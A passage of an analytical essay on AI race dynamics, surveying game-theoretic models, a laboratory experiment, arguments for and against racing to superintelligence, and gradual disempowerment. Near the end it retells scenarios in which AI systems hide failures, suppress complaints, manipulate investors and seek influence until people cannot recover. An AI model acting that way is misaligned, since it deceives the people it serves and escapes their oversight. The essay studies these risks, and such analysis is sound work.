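*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment and can respond to each other. A firm that can hide new capabilities for a time can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break an informal truce. Transparency therefore helps both firms hold back. The two results differ largely because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot respond to each other. Real AI companies see one another's products and adjust their plans, so the 2013 result is a weak argument for secrecy.

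### The danger that remains without a rival

A team with no rivals wins at any safety level s. Its AI succeeds with probability s, so the team does best by choosing s = 1, which makes the chance of disaster zero. In the 2013 model, therefore, the race accounts for all the danger, whatever the values of capability, enmity and the number of teams.

This follows from two assumptions. The first is that a team that takes every precaution faces no risk, and the second is that a lone team has no reason to hurry. Armstrong and his co-authors do not argue for the first. They leave the design of precautions to other research and assume that the chance of disaster rises the more a team skimps on them. That is reasonable for comparing one race with another, but citing the model as evidence that AI is dangerous only because of the race would be circular.

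A simple extension, which is not in their paper, drops the first assumption. Let r be the residual risk, which even the most careful developer cannot remove. The AI then succeeds with probability s(1 − r), so the total risk is

1 − s(1 − r).

The leader's choice of safety stays the same if the residual risk r is equal for both teams. In the example above, setting r = 0.9 cuts the value of the follower's own win from 0.05 to 0.005, and cuts the value of letting the leader win by the same proportion. The follower still has nothing to gain by undercutting, so the leader still chooses s = 0.25. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar effect in another kind of race. A catastrophe would fall on winners and losers alike, so the harm cancels out when the racers compare their options. In models like these, competitors who all know the technology is extremely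 dangerous may race just as hard as competitors who think it is fairly safe.

The total risk changes a great deal, however, and so does the race's share of it (the attributable fraction).

| Residual risk r | Risk with the race (s = 0.25) | Risk without the race (s = 1) | Share due to the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the 2013 model) | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 77.5% | 10% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 50% | 43% |
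| 0.9 | 97.5% | 90% | 8% |

The teams have the same lead, enmity and safety level in every row, so two people could agree completely about how competitors behave and still disagree about whether the race is the main danger or a minor one. They would be disagreeing about r, which the model cannot supply because it depends on whether engineers can control advanced AI, not on how rivals treat each other. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably choose a low value, and MIRI would choose a very high one, at least for any AI that people might build soon.

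The extension is still too simple in at least three ways, and they affect the race's share differently.

- A race may raise r as well as lower s, because it leaves researchers less time to invent new precautions. If r were 0.9 in a race but only 0.5 after decades of patient work, the risk would be 97.5% with the race and 50% without it. The race's share would then be about 49% instead of 8%.
- A lone team might hurry anyway, perhaps because it wants profits or medical advances sooner. If r were 0.1 and the team chose a safety level of 0.8, the risk without a race would be 28% instead of 10%, and the race's share would fall from 87% to 64%.
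- A lone team that knew r was 0.9 might decide not to build the AI at all. The model has no such option, since somebody always wins. If the race were the only reason anyone went ahead, ending it would remove the whole danger even though r was high.

### A model in which safety research takes time

Some later models allow for residual danger, but only with a further judgement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide their computing power among serving customers, researching safety and making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company hopes to win a commercial prize by reaching that point first, but a catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin them all.

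In the model, three racing companies take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the companies as a group would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 5.8%. Measured against that rule, the race accounts for about 92% of the risk. If the rule could delay the companies by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47% and the race's share about 37%. The race's share of the risk therefore depends on how long people are willing to wait.

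The 75% is an input to the model, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he calls the calibration illustrative. If the model starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. In the version that starts from 75%, the chance falls to 53% with two racing companies and rises to 81% with four or five.

The low risk under a common rule depends on how much people learn about safety while they wait. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. That figure comes from another judgement in the same scenario about how much a strict safety regime would help. If people learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only expose them to dangerous systems for longer, and a common rule would not slow the companies at all. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses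 human scientists, perhaps because AI that is still under control could help align its successors. MIRI would dispute that, since it expects the greatest danger from systems beyond that point.

Fudenberg and Koh keep the more optimistic assumption of 2013. In their model, AI carries no risk of disaster as long as its capability stays at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. Because the model assumes this, it can show when rivals would choose to wait for safety research to catch up, but it can't be used to test whether waiting would be enough.

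### What people did in a laboratory race

The first section mentioned a laboratory game in which participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published this experiment in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

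Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Players also received a small number of points each round.

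| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Participants who won or tied could lose all their earnings from the game in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, someone who won or tied after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

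Before collecting data, the two researchers publicly recorded two predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's taste for risk would influence their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% version and 55.8% in the 60% version. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

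The researchers found the effect of falling behind when they explored the data afterwards. After a round in which both participants had played Safe, each step that a participant was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34. Someone who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would therefore choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind. The statistical evidence is weak. If there were no real effect, chance alone would produce one at least this large almost 5% of the time, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. After rounds in which a participant had played Unsafe, being behind was associated with slightly less unsafe play.

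A rival's latest move was a better predictor. For a participant who had just played Safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, the chance rose to about 65% if the rival had just played Unsafe. Despite the paper's title, the experiment is therefore better evidence that people match a reckless rival than that they panic when they fall behind. This is only an association, because each choice also depended on everything that had already happened in the game.

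The researchers acknowledge that their race was short and simple, and that its risks fell only on the player who took them, whereas a failure of advanced AI could harm everyone. Every participant had a rival, and the competition was the same in every version, so the results cannot show how much competition added to unsafe behaviour. Choosing Unsafe also earned more in every round, whatever the rival did, so some participants might have chosen it just as often when playing alone. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that whether such results apply to real AI development depends on the conditions the experiment represents.

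The game's most important feature for residual risk is that a player who always chose Safe could never suffer a setback. Like the 2013 model, the game leaves out the possibility that a careful developer could still fail.

### Two countries and a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, they end up worse off than if neither had. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when a race between two countries has this structure. They credit *Racing to the Precipice* with a foundational framework but think it leaves out the incentives that lead countries to invest in a race.

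In the game, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The first country gains A and the other gains B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AGI, new weapons or war.

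Suppose the other country stays at the baseline. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings the cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × 80, or 20. The next table shows each country's expected payoff when the cost is below 20 and when it is above 20.

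| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| A country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| A country stays at the baseline while the other accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. When the cost is 30, neither country wants to accelerate alone, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to, because it would bear the cost anyway. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, in which both restraint and racing are stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for a similar reason.

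This works only if both countries see the danger. Abraham and her co-authors assume that the two governments have the same information and judge the risks alike. If one thinks the cost is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the first will accelerate, and the second will have a reason to follow. Even if they agree about the risk, each country needs a way to check that the other is holding back.

In a second version of the RAND game, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that accelerates gives up more future benefits. If AGI could arrive in the next round, there may be no later rounds in which to punish a country that accelerates. This suggests that an agreement would be easier to sustain while both sides think AGI is far away, but governments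 may also see the least need for one then.

A later RAND paper by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a bleaker game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike makes competition worse, but adding existential risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation. Like the first RAND game, this one implies that fear of losing control could weaken a race, provided that the race itself makes losing control more likely.

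Abraham and her co-authors list many limits of their model. A country might do better by letting a rival go first and copying it. Accidents caused by haste might provoke a public backlash that slows the country down. The two countries might have different things to gain or lose, and there might be more than two competitors that matter. The danger might also be greater if both countries accelerated than if only one did.

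They also hope the model will help policymakers separate risks that come from the technology itself from risks that countries could avoid by cooperating. The model covers only the second kind, because the cost c arises only if a country accelerates, and patient development carries no loss. If AGI also brought an expected loss of 25 at either pace, every number in the table would fall by 25 and the countries would make the same choices. Cooperation would still spare them c, but not the additional loss of 25.

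## The argument that racing to superintelligence defeats itself

In the RAND game, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma when being first is worth enough to outweigh the dangers of haste. Supporters of a race to superintelligence think being first would be worth almost anything. Their critics reply that such a large prize would make the race extremely dangerous, even for the winner.

### The case for racing

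Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, made an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length work *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He argues that the first country to have superintelligence would hold a decisive advantage, so the United States and its allies must develop it before China does.

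Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, a lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles.

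In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese AI models as no better than those of second-tier American laboratories. But he expected China to compete fiercely once its leaders understood the stakes. He argued that it could already make adequate chips, had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and could easily steal American algorithms. He feared that a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently, because robotic soldiers and police would never rebel.

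Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead buys time for safety. He expects that controlling superhuman AI will raise new technical problems, and that a developer may need to pause for six months at a critical moment or move much of its computing power to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it to do this, but a two-month lead would be too short. He considers a tight race the most dangerous situation. The 2013 model of an AI race supports him on this point, because in the model a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions.

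Aschenbrenner therefore agrees with his critics that people could lose control of superintelligence and that a close race would make this more likely, but he disagrees about the remedy. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also fear falling permanently behind. He would rather the United States win a clear lead and use it to impose safety rules on everyone else, as it did with nuclear non-proliferation. The law and national security publication Lawfare reported that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, which gave him a financial interest in it.

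### Three dangers from the same assumptions

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumptions behind racing for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival. They argue that a racing state would have to survive three dangers: a war between great powers, loss of control, and an extreme concentration of power at home.

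The race could lead to war because a rival might launch a preventive attack, perhaps a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack.

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing either, and the United States would have no need to.
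- The United States might keep its progress secret. That is unlikely, because the project would need conspicuous amounts of electricity, chips and construction.
- China might hold off because it thought it could win. But it would think so only if the race were close.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a long lead so that developers have time for safety. A long lead gives China the most reason to attack, but he most fears a close race, which might prevent an attack. Stopping China from stealing American models would help preserve the lead, but it would also make an attack more tempting.

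Real leaders may be less calculating than this. They may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or decide that attacking a nuclear power is too dangerous. But dismissing it does little to help the case for racing, because leaders who did not believe in superintelligence would not race to build it.

Concentrated power would be a danger even if the AI obeyed perfectly. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies could probably also overpower their own country's institutions. Aschenbrenner hopes American checks and balances would prevent this. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could restrain people with so much power, especially if they had built the system quickly and in secret.

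### How racing leads to loss of control

Katzke and Futerman connect racing to loss of control through the stakes, the speed of development and the pressure to skip precautions.

An AI system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten the survival of the country that built it as soon as that country lost control of it.

A system would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it could beat every rival AI system of its time as well as every army. If AI improved gradually, other countries would stay close behind, or see the danger coming and intervene. A decisive advantage is therefore likely only if AI improves extremely quickly, for example through recursive self-improvement. But control methods that worked on one system might then fail on a vastly more capable successor, and engineers would have very little time to find new ones.

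Competitive pressure increases the risk of losing control of AI. It gives racing states a reason to move people and money from control research to making AI more capable, and to choose faster but riskier development methods.

Only this pressure is clearly an effect of racing. The stakes depend on what the AI can do, and a country without rivals would be just as helpless against it. Speed is partly an effect of racing, because racing makes developers hurry, but Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should also expect rapid progress. The belief that motivates a race is therefore a reason to expect that control will be hard, whether or not anyone races.

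*The Manhattan Trap* uses misalignment and power-seeking to explain how a system might escape control, and this explanation does not involve a rival. The paper therefore shows how a race could raise the risk of losing control, but not that a race creates that risk.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument can show that racing is a bad bet, but not how much danger would remain if nobody raced. Suppose the chance of losing control is 30% with a race. If it would be 25% without one, the race accounts for a sixth of the risk, and if it would be 3%, the race accounts for nine tenths. Their argument is compatible with either figure.

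### Why it might be a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. If it were a prisoner's dilemma, even a disastrous race might be unavoidable. They illustrate the trust dilemma with the following payoffs to one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
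| State races | 2 | 1 |

A state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and nothing if only its rival races. Each state does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, but both states much prefer mutual restraint.

The payoffs also determine how much each side must trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate this threshold, but they argue that imperfect inspections could be enough when mutual restraint is so much better than a race.

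Katzke and Futerman also think inspections are feasible. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom they cite, argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is obeying a treaty may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, because countries could train it in large data centres kept apart from their military AI. But this assumes that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development, which may be difficult when companies keep training more capable general-purpose models for their customers. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

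The most disputed number in the table is the 2 for racing alone. It is low because a lone racer could still provoke an attack, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Aschenbrenner thinks a clear American lead is the best hope of avoiding disaster, so he would presumably give racing alone a much higher number. If that number were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Readers can use the table to see what the two sides disagree about, but not to decide who is right.

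### Why officials might accept the risk

Katzke and Futerman also describe how a rational state might build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will go ahead. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse that decision.

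*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's work on AI. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. The danger grows if several countries accept such a risk.

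This is a warning about how officials might think, not an estimate of the risk or evidence that any government has accepted such a risk. It also assumes the technology is dangerous to begin with. A race could explain why a government would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe, but not why building superintelligence would carry that chance. Without a rival, the same government could wait until the risk was lower.

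Hendrycks and his co-authors treat loss of control as a threat separate from hostile states and terrorists. They propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. States could use covert sabotage and cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strike data centres.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say such threats might buy time, but they are unsure whether states should make them. Sabotaging large data centres would not stop researchers from improving algorithms and chips. If AI projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, states could stop them only with missiles, and a mistaken belief about what a rival was training could start a war. Countries might also build AI specifically to outmanoeuvre their rivals, which could encourage the power-seeking that people fear.

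### Less time for safety research

Supporters of racing can reply that faster AI progress also speeds up alignment research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and can use AI as an assistant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is partly true, but give two reasons to think a race would still do harm.

One reason is that safety tests are useful only to a developer that can act on the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay below the level its developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that capabilities are approaching that level, but this is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

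The other reason is that a race gives researchers less time with each generation of AI. If racing doubles the speed of development, a system that would have been the most advanced for 12 months is replaced after six, so researchers have half as long to learn from it before facing something more dangerous.

How much this lost time matters depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, half the time may be enough. If it requires an idea that nobody will have for decades, a few extra years may not help. Time matters most if the difficulty lies between these extremes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody yet knows how much work alignment will take. Their argument therefore supports caution but does not establish how much risk a race adds.

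They also point out that solving alignment would not make a race safe. They list five kinds of catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI, which the next section covers. Better alignment would directly prevent only the first. Preventing the others would also require laws, diplomacy and institutional changes, and a race may not leave enough time for them.

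### Whether a lead can buy safety

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues described three dangers of racing to superintelligence, two familiar from past arms races and one new. A country that enters an arms race has always risked losing it or provoking a war. With superintelligence, it could also win the race and then lose control of what it had built, leaving AI in the dominant position the country wanted for itself. They call this danger new because earlier weapons had no goals of their own. They trace misalignment to the way developers train AI, and do not claim that racing created the danger.

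This third danger undermines the idea that a country can make itself safe by winning the race. Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's plan because an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and because China might attack before the United States finished or refuse to accept American safety rules afterward. The United States might also choose not to use its lead to work on safety. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment.

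A lead may also be harder to obtain than Aschenbrenner expects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a system might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals, not just one, to give a decisive advantage. But followers can learn from a leader's models or steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five could stop a determined attack by a major state. Rapid self-improvement could produce a longer lead, but it would also increase the chance that nobody controlled the leading system.

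Racing to get ahead also leaves less time for safety research. Suppose that China and the United States would both reach superintelligence in ten years if neither raced. If they race, the United States could get there in six years and China in eight. The United States could then pause for two years of safety work without falling behind, but researchers would have had eight years in total instead of ten. A two-year lead is safer than a two-month lead, as Aschenbrenner says, but it may still be more dangerous than no race. Research on nearly superintelligent systems may be worth much more than earlier research, as he could reply, but countries that were not racing could also pause at that point.

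Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a series of payoff tables to combine their doubts about a lead with the dangers of racing. They start with the view of someone who favours racing and revise it in three steps.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of a supporter of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
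| After doubting that a decisive lead is likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma after the first revision, because a state still does best by racing while its rival holds back. After the second, racing is never worse for a state than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Only the last revision produces a trust dilemma. Their case for restraint therefore depends on cooperation being possible and valuable, as well as on a race being dangerous. With their final numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too, a higher threshold than the 11% in Katzke and Futerman's example.

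Some cooperation might be possible even during a race. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share solutions to the alignment problem. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI more obedient could also make it a more useful weapon, so a government that feared giving its rival a decisive advantage might keep the method secret.

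### Pressure from smaller wars

Even an agreement between the United States and China would leave other conflicts in which people might take risks with AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts in 2024 that involved at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

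Kempkey and colleagues suggest three ways such conflicts could make loss of control more likely or more harmful. An army short of time and people might use an AI system before anyone had properly tested it. A government weakened by a long war might give AI wider access to information and more authority to act without approval. And if something went wrong in a war zone, outsiders might struggle to notice it, work out that AI was responsible, or reach the system to shut it down.

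They call this their most speculative hypothesis and do not try to quantify it. They are unsure whether making AI safer would make it less useful in war, and whether commanders would accept unreliable systems at all. A commander might well prefer a predictable weapon, since a mistake in battle could be disastrous. The hypothesis also applies only if the parties to these conflicts obtain highly capable AI.

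If the hypothesis is right, ending the race between the superpowers would leave some competitive pressure in place. Even then, a war would give people a reason to use an already unsafe system or give it more power, but it would not make the system misaligned. Loss of control does not always require haste either. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Any one of these programmes could take a risk that others had refused, even if nobody was racing.

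### Whether China is racing

A common reply to all these arguments is that China will race whatever the United States does. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters of racing make this claim more often than they argue that a race would be worth provoking. If China would race regardless, American restraint would achieve much less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they consider such certainty unrealistic.

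Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, disputes the claim in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. He argues that China's AI strategy puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley is pursuing superintelligence. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

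Some evidence supports this view. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers released many leading models for anyone to download. A country seeking a decisive advantage would be unlikely to give its best models away. They also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign of a race to AGI in China's public statements or in the available evidence about its spending.

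American technology companies have also had reasons to promote the idea of a race, though they may still be right about it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how they have promoted it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It lists Wang among those who have argued for years that America must win, which makes his warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* more striking. The investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation. Rendall and colleagues think some of these people probably believe what they say and others may be exaggerating.

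There is less evidence on the other side, but enough to make certainty unwise. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was beginning to talk about superintelligence. A lack of public statements is also weak evidence that China isn't racing, since a government seeking a decisive advantage might hide its plans. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start racing once its leaders understood the stakes, so his argument didn't depend on it already doing so in 2024. Google similarly seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT but became a serious competitor within a year and a half.

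That prediction is hard to test because American policy could make it come true. If the United States races to stay ahead of China, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race too. A Chinese effort that began this way would seem to prove Aschenbrenner right, even if American restraint could have prevented it. A later section covers contacts between the two governments over AI in 2026.

Ó hÉigeartaigh does think American companies are racing. If he is right, much of the pressure to cut corners comes from companies that a single government could regulate without first needing a treaty with China.

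## Losing control gradually through competition

Companies compete to build AI, and banks, retailers and armies compete to use it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this wider competition could permanently take control away from people even if no AI system rebelled. Firms, states and cultures that relied on AI would outcompete those that relied on people, and institutions would gradually lose their reasons to serve people.

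Gradual loss of control is the hardest case to classify as one danger or the other, because competition causes it. *Against racing to AGI* points out that each system involved may be doing what its own user intends.

### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions roughly serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work and think for them, which is easier to overlook because it has always been true. A company needs staff, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper. AI that replaces people weakens both kinds of influence.

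Most people live on wages, and companies make what wage earners will buy. If AI does the same work for less, wages shrink as a share of the economy, and companies gain more by selling to AI's owners and to other automated companies. Workers could still grow richer for a while. As an invented example, suppose the economy grows twentyfold while the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 5%. Total wages rise by about two thirds but buy only a twentieth of what the economy produces. If automated companies wanted the same land and electricity as workers, the companies could outbid them.

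A state that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and employed. It also needs them as soldiers, police officers and officials. A ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd may soon lose power. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, the state could function without its citizens' cooperation. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear. Oil-rich countries are a rough parallel. Some political scientists think governments feel less pressure to listen to their citizens when they need little tax from them.

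Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Until recently, every song, news story and political idea needed people to create it and pass it on, so ideas that ruined everyone who held them spread less easily. AI can now write, perform and keep people company. If AI systems produced most of what people read, and increasingly read one another's work, ideas could spread without doing people any good.

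Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of control in one area to cause losses in the others. An automated industry could pay for lobbying and friendly news coverage. Voters who got their news from its products might see little wrong, and a government that relied on its taxes would hesitate to regulate it, so it would grow further. People normally use one institution to correct another, but this would also become less effective. Workers who lose their jobs can ask the state for an income, but if the state funds that income by taxing AI companies, it has a new reason to protect them.

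### How one firm gives up its decisions

Suppose a furniture retailer sells £420,000 of goods a day and keeps 4% as profit. Its managers decide what to stock and what to charge. Using AI for this instead could save the retailer 5% of sales, but the AI would make about 2,000 small decisions a day. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 42 full-time staff. At £200 a day each, they cost £8,400, or 2% of sales, which reduces the saving to 3%.

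| What happens | The retailer's profit, as a share of its original sales |
|---|---|
| All retailers rely on managers | 4% |
| Rivals switch to AI with human checks and cut prices by 3%, and the retailer matches their prices | 1% |
| The retailer switches to AI with human checks | 4% |
| Rivals drop the checks and cut prices by another 2%, and the retailer matches them again | 2% |
| The retailer drops the checks | 4% |

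The retailer ends up with the profit it started with. Its customers benefit by paying 5% less, but nobody in the industry checks the decisions any more. The AI may have warned the directors that the checks were catching expensive mistakes. The directors can still order the checks to resume, but the retailer's profit would halve and investors might replace them. Each board therefore still controls its own AI, but the industry as a whole can't easily bring the checks back.

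Ending the race to build AI would not end this competition to use it. If every developer agreed to build nothing more powerful, the retailers would still use the systems they had to compete with each other. Such an agreement would help, because weaker AI can take over fewer decisions. But the retailers would also need a rule for themselves, such as a legal duty to have people check certain decisions. This would cost every retailer the same 2%, so obeying it would put none at a disadvantage unless foreign rivals were exempt.

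### Christiano's measurable goals

Three earlier writers described similar futures, and they disagree about whether aligned AI would prevent them. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, mostly blames the goals AI systems pursue. Christiano notes that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can learn this way to reduce the number of crimes people report, but learning to prevent crime is harder because nobody can directly count unreported crimes. In his scenario, the gap between the two goals widens as AI improves, until automated police meet their target by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors still "own" profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have influence.

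Christiano expects people to correct such problems for a while, until the whole system becomes too complicated for human reasoning. A country that slowed down would quickly fall behind others, economically and militarily. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer. In the second part of the essay, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and behave well until a war or disaster leaves people unable to recover. This scenario is closer to the sudden takeover described in an earlier section.

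He introduces these as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", which means getting AI to try to do what its users want. Police AI that truly tried to prevent crime would not hide it. But in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. The owner of an AI system can always refuse a proposal they cannot understand, but they then give up whatever the AI could have achieved, and a competitor who says yes will get ahead.

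### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, thinks aligning individual systems may not be enough. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that helps managers and then replaces them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers are being harmed. By the time people realise the web does not serve them, they depend on it and cannot stop it. It eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen they need.

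Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand better reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and the others follow. He compares the recurring ending to a group of friends reaching a restaurant on foot. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so persuading the whole group to change its plans can be easier than diverting one person. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would leave all the other companies under pressure to compete. Critch therefore wants both AI that strongly opposes harm to people and weaker competitive pressure, and calls both arguably necessary.

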